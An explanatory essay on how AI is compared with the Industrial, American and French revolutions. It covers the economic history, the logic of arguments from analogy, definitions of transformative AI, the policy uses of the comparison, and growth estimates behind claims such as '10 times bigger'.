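# The Industrial Revolution, the American and French Revolutions, and AI: What the Comparisons Show

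## What happened in the revolutions that AI is compared with?

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanised, coal-powered production that began in Britain, and historians conventionally date it from about 1760 to 1840. In the same decades, the American Revolution ended British rule over thirteen colonies and created the United States, and the French Revolution brought down one of Europe's oldest monarchies. Economists, politicians and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now compare advanced AI with the Industrial Revolution, often to convey how large a change they expect. Some writers also look to the American and French revolutions for political ideals that might guide that change.

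### The Industrial Revolution in Britain

In the middle of the eighteenth century, people made most English cloth at home. Women and girls spun the yarn, and men wove it or sold it. Spinning was the slow stage. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's German collaborator, wrote in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) that one weaver needed three spinners and often still had to wait for yarn.

James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, eased the shortage in 1764 with the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine with sixteen or eighteen spindles instead of the spinning wheel's one. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame. The jenny could fit in a cottage, but Arkwright's frame needed a water wheel, so workers had to come to the machine, and factories spread through cotton spinning as a result. By 1789 the journalist William Combe was marvelling at a single wheel that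 spun more than 4,000 threads at once.

Steam came into this story slowly. James Watt also took out a patent in 1769, for a steam engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel. The main cylinder stayed hot, and the engine burned much less coal. According to Oregon State University's *The Industrial Revolution*, engines of this kind pumped water from mines and drove the bellows of iron foundries before they powered textile mills. Steam first drove cotton spinning in 1785, after engineers had adapted the engine to turn a shaft. (Engels dated Arkwright's and Watt's inventions a few years before their patents, and in 1892 he conceded that his outline was inexact in certain details.)

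Once yarn was plentiful, weaving became the slow stage. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it could not compete with a good hand-weaver until the early nineteenth century. Even in the mid-1830s, according to figures Engels collected, the British cotton industry had 250,000 hand-looms and only 110,000 power looms.

Coal linked cotton to the other industries. Steam engines burned it and also drained the mines it came from. As charcoal became more expensive, ironmasters learned to smelt with coke, which is baked coal, and in the 1780s a new process called puddling let them turn coke-smelted iron into wrought iron. British iron output rose from about 17,000 tons in 1740 to nearly 700,000 in 1834. Some of this iron went into railways, and the first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Cotton grew even faster. Imports of raw cotton rose from under 5 million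 pounds a year in the early 1770s to 528 million in 1841. But figures for single industries exaggerate the growth of the whole economy. Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found steam added much to productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

### The American and French revolutions

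The American Revolution grew out of a quarrel over taxes. Britain had won the Seven Years' War in 1763 at great expense, and Parliament tried to recover some of the cost by taxing North American colonists, who had no elected representatives there. Fighting began in 1775. In July 1776 the colonies adopted the Declaration of Independence, which Thomas Jefferson had drafted, and in 1783 Britain recognised the new country. A convention wrote the federal Constitution in 1787. Four years later the states ratified its first ten amendments, the Bill of Rights, which guarantee trial by jury and bar the federal government from restricting speech or worship.

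France had supported the Americans with money, ships and troops, and the debts helped bankrupt the French crown. In 1789 Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had not met since 1614. The commoners declared themselves a National Assembly, a Paris crowd stormed the Bastille prison, and in August the Assembly adopted the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen. A republic replaced the monarchy in 1792 and executed thousands of supposed enemies in the Terror of 1793–94. General Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in November 1799 and later made himself emperor.

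| Years | Industrial Revolution | American Revolution | French Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 1764: Hargreaves invents the jenny. 1769: Arkwright and Watt take out their patents | 1765: Parliament imposes the Stamp Act on the colonies | |
| 1770s | 1779: Samuel Crompton's "mule" combines the jenny with Arkwright's frame | 1775: war begins. 1776: Declaration of Independence | 1778: France enters the American war |
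| 1780s | 1785: steam first drives cotton spinning | 1783: Britain recognises independence. 1787: a convention writes the Constitution | 1789: fall of the Bastille; Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen |
| 1790s | 1797: Britain has about 900 cotton factories | 1791: Bill of Rights | 1792: republic. 1793–94: Terror. 1799: Napoleon seizes power |
| 1800–1840 | 1830: the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens | | |

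Some of the same people took part in both political revolutions. The Marquis de Lafayette crossed the Atlantic in 1777, served with George Washington and went home a convinced reformer. When he drafted a declaration of rights for France in 1789, he asked Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, to comment on it. Richardson (2026), in *A Tale of Two Revolutions*, finds in Lafayette's text the same principles that Jefferson had set out in 1776, adapted to a country that still had a king.

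Both men took those principles from the Enlightenment, a movement of the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that used reason, evidence and individual rights to challenge inherited authority. Many of its writers held that people have natural rights because they are human, not because a ruler grants them. If so, a government needs the consent of the people it governs, and the people may replace a government that violates their rights. John Locke made this argument in England in 1689, and Jefferson put it near the beginning of the Declaration of Independence.

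Enlightenment writers also believed that people could permanently improve their lives by learning how the world works and using what they learned. Some inventors and politicians shared this belief. Katigbak's *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* takes its title from an epigram that the French economist Turgot wrote for Benjamin Franklin, who had experimented with electricity before he helped to found the United States. It also quotes a 1790 letter to James Watt from his friend Erasmus Darwin, a physician, who felt himself becoming "all French both in chemistry & politics".

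### A name borrowed from France

The phrase "industrial revolution" was a comparison with events in France. The word "revolution" once meant a return to the starting point, as with the seasons or the tides. During the eighteenth century, as Katigbak relates, people came to use it for a permanent break with the past, and the events of 1789 made that meaning common. Observers of British industry were already using the word. In 1788 the agricultural writer Arthur Young wrote of a revolution in the making of woollens, and in 1789 Combe thought that Arkwright's machine had foreshadowed "a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain".

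The earliest known use of the phrase "industrial revolution" is in a 1799 letter by Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French envoy, who announced that France had joined the race to industrialise. The newspaper *Le Moniteur Universel* printed a headline about a "Grande Révolution Industrielle" in 1827, and the French economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote of *la révolution industrielle* in 1837.

Engels wrote in 1845 that the industrial revolution was "of the same importance for England as the political revolution for France". He thought that politics in France and manufacture in England had each drawn into public life the classes that had stood outside it, and he called the English working class the mightiest result of the transformation. His book was in German and was not translated into English until 1887. By then the historian Arnold Toynbee had established the term "industrial revolution" in English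 through lectures published in 1884, a year after his death.

Toynbee passed on a selective picture of the Industrial Revolution. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, traces it to political argument in Britain between the 1780s and the 1830s. Free traders cited cotton exports as a triumph of open competition, while campaigners for shorter hours drew attention to conditions in the cotton mills. In 1824 ministers backed a statue of James Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before. This focus on cotton and steam obscured the older, slower growth of craft industries. The resulting account fits the district around Manchester well but fits Birmingham, which has a longer industrial history, rather poorly.

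Historians still disagree about the name "Industrial Revolution". Rondo Cameron called it "grossly misleading" because machinery improved gradually over two centuries, while Pat Hudson and Maxine Berg replied that such critics underplay how fast and how far industry changed. Hardy accepts that the rise of cotton and the adoption of steam were important. His evidence concerns which facts people noticed, and it gives a reason for caution about any comparison that assumes one or two machines suddenly transformed the nation, because that assumption comes in good part from parliamentary speeches.

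### The dual revolution

In *The Age of Revolution* (1962), the British historian Eric Hobsbawm treated the British industrial revolution and the French political revolution as a single turning point in modern history, the "dual revolution", and followed its effects from 1789 to 1848. Britain supplied the machines and the economic power, while France supplied much of the political vocabulary, including democracy, nationalism and liberalism (here meaning government by consent, individual rights and markets under law). Hobsbawm argued that the political and economic changes fused and strengthened one another.

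Hobsbawm's thesis pairs the Industrial Revolution in Britain with the French Revolution and leaves out the American one. Britain industrialised without overthrowing its monarchy, and France overthrew its monarchy before it had many factories. The thesis is therefore mainly about the combined effects of the two revolutions, and a reader can accept it without deciding whether either caused the other. It complicates using the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI. If Hobsbawm is right, new machines and new political ideas together produced the world of 1848, and someone who credits only the machines will expect too much, or the wrong things, from AI.

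### How an argument from analogy works

Most claims that AI will repeat the Industrial Revolution are arguments from analogy. Such an argument begins with a known case, picks out features that a new case shares with it, and infers a similar outcome:

- Case A had features F and G, and it ended in outcome O.
- Case B also has features F and G.
- So case B will probably end in outcome O.

A long list of shared features does little by itself to support an inference from case A to case B. The inference holds only if those features caused the outcome in case A and nothing peculiar to case B prevents the same outcome.

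When the spinning jenny made yarn plentiful, cloth became cheaper, people bought more of it, and employers in Lancashire wanted more weavers. Wages rose, and Engels reports that a single weaver quite often earned two pounds a week. The jenny raised weavers' wages because it gave them more yarn to weave, whereas the power loom did the weaving itself. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Kishtainy notes, hand-loom weavers in Manchester were working eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay. A weaver who expected the power loom to have the same effects as the jenny would have correctly predicted cheaper cloth but wrongly predicted higher wages.

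A difference between AI and steam counts against comparing them only if it bears on what caused the outcome, since any two cases differ in many ways. Anyone who draws the comparison must also say what that cause was. This is hard for the Industrial Revolution because historians have proposed many causes, including cheap coal, secure government, productive farming and available capital.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, draws a very modest conclusion from the agricultural revolution, when people took up farming, and the industrial one. New technologies and ideas, produced by human intelligence, seem to him to have driven both. Because two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. This conclusion does not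 depend on a detailed theory of what caused the revolutions, and it does not include a date or probability for the next one. When Karnofsky went further and put the chance of such a transition through AI at 10% or more within twenty years, he relied largely on conversations with AI researchers about recent technical progress.

### Transformative AI and degrees of transformation

Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation wanted a term for AI that would matter most to the world, whether or not it resembled a human mind, and chose "transformative AI". Karnofsky defined this as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

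The term "transformative AI" is defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. It describes an effect on history, whereas other terms of the time describe a machine. "Artificial general intelligence", for example, means a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can. By definition, then, transformative AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and historical research cannot count for or against that statement. Evidence can still bear on whether any AI system will ever fit the description. The definition also covers only the size of the change, so a transition could match the Industrial Revolution in size but affect workers quite differently or take a tenth of the time.

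"Comparable" leaves a great deal to judgement, as Karnofsky recognised, and he added a more detailed definition with three alternatives:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists need to do, unaided, to develop some other technology that then drives a transition on this scale.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
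- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

The test of jobs and wages is the only one that doesn't refer to past revolutions, and an economist could in principle apply it using labour statistics. Karnofsky thinks a system that met any of the three tests would quite likely, though not certainly, meet the shorter definition too.

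Many readers took the definition of transformative AI to mean something much milder. People commonly count three earlier industrial revolutions, the first brought by steam, the second by electricity in the late nineteenth century, and the third by computing and telecommunications in the late twentieth. Calling AI the "fourth industrial revolution" places it in that series. Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* to correct this reading. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything he could attribute to the second or third, the Black Death or the two world wars. Two people who both call AI "a new industrial revolution" may therefore expect vastly different amounts of change.

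Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to remove the ambiguity by separating degrees of transformation. Every degree involves what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth, meaning how many parts of life they reach, and in extremity, meaning how large they are for their time. This gives three levels:

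| Level | What would change | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, with radical shifts in the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

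The parallels at the middle level are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. The labels can be confusing, because what Open Philanthropy calls "transformative AI" belongs at the top level of this scheme, which is labelled "radically transformative". The boundaries between levels are also a matter of judgement. AI surveillance counts as narrow if it alters only policing and privacy, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that it could have much broader effects if it made authoritarian rule permanent.

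They point out that the top level has no single invention as its parallel. Historians do not agree that the steam engine, the obvious candidate, brought about the Industrial Revolution by itself. A cluster of technologies together with social conditions seems a better description. AI may be less of an exception than it looks, because the term covers a set of methods that produce many technologies, from language processing to robotics.

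The levels need not come in order, either. Steam power went on to reshape a whole economy, while nuclear weapons transformed war without directly causing comparable change elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether AI would pass through the lower levels before reaching the highest. If it skipped them, governments would have to prepare without the warning that smaller changes might have given.

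## Who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, and what do they use the comparison to argue?

The comparison is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced in 1955. In the late 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared computers with the machines of the Industrial Revolution to warn that computers threatened jobs. Later writers have used the same history to argue for guaranteed incomes, public planning, deregulation and investment in data centres.

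### From Wiener to the "fourth industrial revolution"

Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), called the first industrial revolution "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". His example was that no labourer with a pick could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computers to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive this second revolution, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

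Wiener wrote that automatic machines have most of the economic properties of slave labour, so people who compete with them must accept the terms of slave labour. He did not know whether relieving people of menial work would be good in itself, but he objected to letting the market decide and wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling. Officials of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, listened to him sympathetically but could do little. In August 1949 he tried again with a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, the UAW.

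That year the *New York Times* commissioned an essay from Wiener on the coming machine age, in which he warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". According to io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*, the newspaper asked for two rewrites and did not publish the essay in his lifetime. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents the phrase as an unconditional prediction, but Wiener wrote that the cruelty would come if factories adopted the new machines and went on valuing human beings as they did then.

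In the 1954 edition of his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted that automatic control would become established within ten to twenty years, or within five if a major war broke out. He expected the resulting unemployment to make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", though he had become less pessimistic since the first edition, after meeting business managers who took the danger seriously. American unemployment stayed far below 1930s levels for the next twenty years. Wiener was badly wrong about the pace, but computers of that period could do only a small part of the routine judging he had in mind, so his failed forecast is weak evidence about what happens once machines can do most of it.

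In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The committee saw simultaneous revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It wrote that production by cybernation differed from industrial production as much as industrial production had differed from farming.

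The committee thought the rules of the Industrial Revolution, which Wiener had treated as a precedent, no longer applied. An industrial economy distributes most of its output through wages. If machines could produce almost everything with little human help, people without jobs could not buy the goods, and factories would stand idle while households were poor. The committee therefore proposed an adequate income for every family "as a matter of right". It rejected calls to slow technology down and wanted public planners to encourage cybernation, with government licences to regulate its speed and direction. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that the proposed public works programme belonged to the old economy of scarcity.

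The committee mistook a weak labour market for the start of a new era. Its evidence covered only a few years. Output per hour grew by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, yet official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5%. By the committee's count, private industry created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 through its own efforts. The White House promised "thoughtful consideration". By 1969 unemployment had fallen to about 3.5%. Spending on the Vietnam War helped, and the committee had warned that military budgets were hiding job losses, but private employers also hired millions of people.

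Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, returned to Wiener's contrast between arm and brain in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argued that the steam engine had multiplied muscle power and that digital technology was now doing the same for mental power. They expected both abundance and widening income gaps. They favoured a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, over an unconditional income because they thought people needed work as well as money.

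Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, published *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* in 2016. AI was one of many technologies he covered, alongside gene editing, 3D printing and new materials. He argued that the speed and breadth of these changes, and their effect on whole systems, set them apart from the earlier computing revolution. The title soon became a slogan in government strategies and conference programmes. Writers number the revolutions differently. Wiener called the computer age the second industrial revolution, while Schwab gave that place to electricity.

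### What speakers now use the comparison for

Recent speakers mostly draw one of four conclusions from the Industrial Revolution. Each needs a further assumption before it applies to AI.

| Purpose | What the speaker takes from the Industrial Revolution | What must also be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Work changed, and people eventually grew richer | People will still have paid work to move into |
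| Warning | Some trades were ruined, and the wider gains came late | Owners of the technology will again gain first |
| A call for institutions | New laws and public bodies helped to spread the gains | Governments can build their equivalents in time |
| Investment or urgency | The change was huge, and early industrialisers pulled ahead | The change will be as large, and an early lead will last |

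In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear but expected people to find new things to do and to want, as they had after the Industrial Revolution.

A writer for the newsletter Platypus Economics responds to a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The writer cites the economic historian Hillary Vipond's research on Victorian bootmaking, in which machines transformed the work without reducing the number of workers. The writer concedes that "Victorian bootmaking is not the same thing as a large language model" and claims only that such an outcome is possible, which one case is enough to show. But a steady total can hide a great deal of hardship, since the number of bootmakers would stay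 the same if factories dismissed older craftsmen and hired an equal number of young machine operators.

Amodei has also used nineteenth-century economics to make a hopeful argument, citing the Jevons paradox in May 2026 (Fortune 2026). The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. If AI makes programming or legal advice cheaper, customers may likewise buy so much more of it that employment grows. Amodei paired this with Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole.

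Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and the remaining tenth still takes a person as long as before. Each worker can then complete ten times as much, so employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much of the work. Once AI can do the last tenth too, the argument from these two ideas fails altogether. Amodei added the caveat that AI is moving faster than past technologies, which gives demand less time to catch up.

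People who use the comparison as a warning often begin with the hand-loom weavers. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that economists fear AI could put whole sectors out of work, as the mechanised mills did, but hope that, if handled well, it might restore some of the middle-skill jobs that computers removed. Carl Benedikt Frey gives a similar warning at book length, as do Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Wassily Leontief more bleakly compared workers to the horses that engines replaced.

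Much of the disagreement between the hopeful and the worried is about how many years to include when judging the Industrial Revolution. Kishtainy, relying on Robert Allen's estimates, writes that British wages began to keep pace with productivity after the middle of the nineteenth century. A weaver who was thirty in 1810 would have been seventy by then. Living standards were higher by 1900, but in 1840 there was a generation that had worked through the change without much benefit.

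Calls for new institutions usually start from that delay. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that "outcomes depend less on technological capability and more on the institutional frameworks" around it. He attributes the political tension of industrialisation to concentrated ownership rather than to factories themselves. He sees a similar concentration in the few companies that control computing power, data and platforms, and recommends competition rules, wage insurance, rapid retraining and treating access to computing power as public infrastructure. Pope Leo XIV chose his name in 2025 partly because Leo XIII had written about labour in the industrial age.

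Makrehchi also argues that societies adapted to earlier upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, by creating new institutions. This gives some grounds for confidence, though several of those adjustments took decades or longer. Makrehchi himself thinks treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow for software.

Investors tend to care more about the size of the change than about its timing. In Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, an investor at the American venture capital firm describes a ride in a driverless car and distinguishes two revolutions: "The physical one is 200 years old. The cognitive one has barely started." Wiener drew the same distinction and concluded that ordinary people might soon have nothing to sell, but for an investor it means that most of the profits are still to come. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies much of the industry's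 hardware, calls data centres "AI factories" and speaks of a new industrial revolution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that the change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster.

Each of these speakers leads or works for a business that gains if customers and governments expect a large change. That interest doesn't make their estimate of its scale wrong, but it does mean that their agreement with one another adds little to the evidence for it.

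### Opposite policies from the same history

Governments also use the comparison to argue for urgency. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the president's Council of Economic Advisers begins with the "Great Divergence", the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's phrase for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The council asks whether we should expect a second divergence if AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. It calls the future impact uncertain but presents the Trump administration's programme of faster innovation, more infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports as the way to keep America ahead.

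The full paper draws the parallel more strongly. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) quotes the economists calling AI "a profound economic inflection point" for countries that embrace it. They also compared spending on AI with the building of the railways, and credited it with raising American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025, according to AI News (2026). However, construction spending counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not the railway or data centre later proves useful, so the figure alone cannot confirm that AI will transform the economy.

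Kishtainy looks at the same industrialising Britain and recommends that governments steer AI. He fears that companies with little concern for the wider economy are making most of the choices and aiming AI mainly at automating tasks people already do. He would rather see AI that creates work, for example by helping teachers and health workers design a programme for each pupil or patient. He argues that governments in the early nineteenth century had few ways to influence technology like this, but that governments today have many.

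These two accounts of the past are compatible, since Britain could pull ahead of other countries while many British workers' pay did not rise. The two sides disagree about whether a national lead in technology will benefit workers if the government doesn't also influence what the technology is for. Those who argue for acceleration and deregulation assume that it will, or that falling behind another country would be worse for workers than an unequal boom at home. Kishtainy denies that the benefits will spread by themselves. Evidence about why British wages eventually rose might settle the matter, but a better estimate of how far Britain outgrew its rivals would not.

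The case for deregulation also depends on what caused the Great Divergence. Pomeranz attributed much of Europe's lead to conveniently located coal and to land and resources in the Americas. If he is right, the history supports the American programme's policies on energy and infrastructure more than its policies on regulation. The council could still defend deregulation on other grounds, but the Great Divergence would not be evidence for it.

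### What research on AI metaphors has found

If the same comparison can serve such different policies, it matters whether comparisons influence policy at all. Matthijs Maas reviewed the research in 2023 in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He found five stages at which a metaphor can have an effect:

- Inventors and investors choose what to build. The description of an electric car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
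- Researchers choose which effects of a technology to study, and with what methods.
- Campaigners and officials decide which problems deserve attention.
- Policymakers decide which remedies fit. If data is "oil", it belongs to whoever extracts it, but if it is "labour", the people who generate it have a claim.
- Legislators and judges fit the technology into existing law. In copyright cases, plaintiffs have called image generators "collage tools", while others have likened them to an inspector who measures works of art.

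One of Maas's examples is cybernetics, Wiener's own field. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners denounced it as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Soviet philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines. Computers remained a priority for the state and the military, but researchers came to treat them only as tools for human thinkers. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

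Maas catalogued 55 analogies for AI, two of which refer to the Industrial Revolution. "Fourth industrial revolution" draws attention to changes in industry and political economy. "Revolutionary technology" suggests effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Neither points to a specific law, whereas calling AI a "product" leads quickly to product safety rules. This may help explain why people can use the industrial comparison to argue for almost any programme.

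He takes no side between the analogies and suggests that an analogy cannot strictly be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a descriptive metaphor, but an analogy used to forecast wages can be wrong, because the forecast can turn out false.

The experimental evidence that metaphors change people's opinions is weaker than the case studies suggest. Psychologists have described crime to people as either a "beast" or a "virus" and then asked how to respond to it. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors that members of the public use for AI, reports that those who read about a virus preferred rehabilitation to punishment. In Maas's more modest account of a 2011 experiment, the virus wording increased support for public-health responses, but most participants still preferred law and order.

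A newer experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), gave 815 participants passages that either did or did not describe AI in human terms. The wording made no substantial difference to their views, but a text that explicitly discussed the dangers of AI did change them. Hou and colleagues allow that repeated exposure to descriptions of AI in human terms over a longer period might have a larger effect.

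Neither experiment used a historical comparison. "AI is like the Industrial Revolution" is closer to an explicit claim than to a choice of wording, so it could have more influence than human-like language did, particularly on officials who hear it for years. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which draws on public discourse and interviews with technology professionals, identifies whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main disputes over how to frame the technology. It also raises the possibility that such disputes affect how soon a general-purpose technology raises productivity. If they do, arguments about whether AI resembles steam could slightly change how quickly firms adopt it, though researchers have not yet measured such an effect.

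## Was the Industrial Revolution as large and fast as AI is expected to be?

British growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow by twentieth-century standards, yet the two centuries after 1800 changed human life more than the previous three thousand years. Historians who call the change slow are looking at a few decades in one country, while forecasters who call it enormous usually mean the whole world up to the present. A prediction that AI will be bigger or faster than the Industrial Revolution can be modest or extraordinary, depending on which period and place the speaker has in mind.

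### Slow growth in Britain

Until the early 1980s, the standard estimates showed British industry surging in the late eighteenth century. Harley's new indices of industrial production, in *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), showed growth about a third slower than those estimates. Slower growth towards the 1841 level of output implies a higher starting level, and Harley put industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century at nearly twice the earlier figure.

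Nicholas Crafts and Harley then revised the figures for the whole economy. An older estimate was that productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) grew by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830. Their figures imply about 0.35% a year for that period and only 0.1% a year between 1760 and 1800. Cotton and iron improved rapidly but, like steam before 1830, were too small a part of the economy to raise the average much.

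Crafts later checked these results against new evidence on employment. More people had worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than historians assumed in the 1980s, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than the revised figures suggested. That growth was still slower than earlier writers had claimed, and Crafts judged the overall picture "basically intact".

A team led by Stephen Broadberry has since estimated output year by year back to 1270. Crafts and Mills (2016) analysed annual estimates of this kind in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* and found no trend growth in income per person before the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it.

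Between 1700 and 1870, British income per head grew by about 0.48% a year. At that rate, income takes about 145 years to double, and it would have risen by a little under half between 1760 and 1840, the conventional dates of the Industrial Revolution. Britain's growth was distinctive because it continued, whereas earlier booms in north-western Europe had given way to stagnation after a few decades.

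### A large change for the world

Figures that cover thousands of years, by contrast, show a sharp change soon after 1800. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser compared the years from 1000 BCE to 1760 with those from 1800 to 2000 on six measures: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, the share of people living in democracies, and military capacity, a stand-in for technology in general. All six had barely changed in the millennia before.

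Average life expectancy probably stayed within a range of about five years before industrialisation. By 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. World income per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. It therefore grew by well under 0.1% a year before 1800, about 0.8% in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6% in the second half and 2.3% in the twentieth century.

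Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or social ties. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew a gently rising line through the centuries before 1800, and his energy and military figures cover only the leading regions of East and West. These gaps do little to weaken his main finding, because the later changes are much larger than any plausible error. More seriously, he assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the gains that followed, including penicillin and universal suffrage. He calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong".

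The measures also moved less closely together in England, the first country to industrialise. Research described on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022) found that rising material living standards in early industrial England did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours.

Muehlhauser took his income figures from the economist Brad DeLong, who now places the main break later than 1800. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong objects to the common claim that nothing happened before then. Better farming methods once led to larger populations rather than higher incomes, a pattern Thomas Malthus described in 1798, so a chart of income per head hides most early progress. DeLong therefore multiplies average income by the square root of population to get a rough index of technology. The square root is a compromise between ignoring population and counting it in full, and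 he doesn't insist on it.

DeLong's index of world technology grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1770, by 0.33% from 1770 to 1870 and by at least 2.1% after 1870. (DeLong also gives the rate for 1770 to 1870 as 0.45%, but the levels in his index fit 0.33%.) The Industrial Revolution roughly doubled the pace of progress, and the age of electricity, chemicals and company research laboratories then raised it sixfold.

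Part of the disagreement is over what "industrial revolution" means. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term for both the arrival of steam and coal in Britain and the era of continuous growth that followed. This broad meaning includes the gains since 1870, which are left out if the term means only Britain between 1760 and 1840.

### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

The best-known numerical comparison is Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI will be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports an interview in which he qualified the speed with "maybe". By June 2026, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he had dropped the qualifier. He said that artificial general intelligence would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, over a decade instead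 of a century. He multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X" and added that this was probably an underestimate.

Hassabis doesn't name a unit. Some measures could not rise on this scale at all, because extreme poverty cannot fall below zero and ten times the gain in life expectancy since 1800 would be 360 years. Income has no such ceiling, but the result varies enormously with the yardstick:

| Yardstick | What happened then | What it would mean for AI |
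|---|---|---|
| British growth rate | 0.48% a year, 1700–1870 | Ten times the rate is about 5% a year |
| Size of the British gain | About 60% in a century at that rate | Ten times the gain in a decade needs about 22% a year |
| Size of the world gain | Income per head rose about 3.4 times, 1800–1900 | Ten times the gain in a decade needs about 38% a year |
| Jump in world growth | From under 0.1% to between 1% and 2% a year | The same jump from today's 2% or so gives 20% to 40% a year |
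| Pace of technology on DeLong's index | Roughly doubled after 1770 | Another doubling gives about 4% a year |

South Korea and China both grew by more than 5% a year for decades, although they were adopting technologies that richer countries had already developed. The United States has averaged about 2% per person since the late nineteenth century, so 5% would still be remarkable for a country at the technological frontier. Growth of 20% or more would have no precedent in any large economy.

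The calculation from the jump in world growth gives an extreme result even without Hassabis's multiplication by ten. It is also the least reliable, because it divides by the very small ancient growth rate. A rise in income from 90 to 200 over 2,800 years is growth of about 0.03% a year, and using that figure instead of 0.1% triples the forecast. Historians cannot measure ancient growth to a few hundredths of a per cent, so the forecast is of little use.

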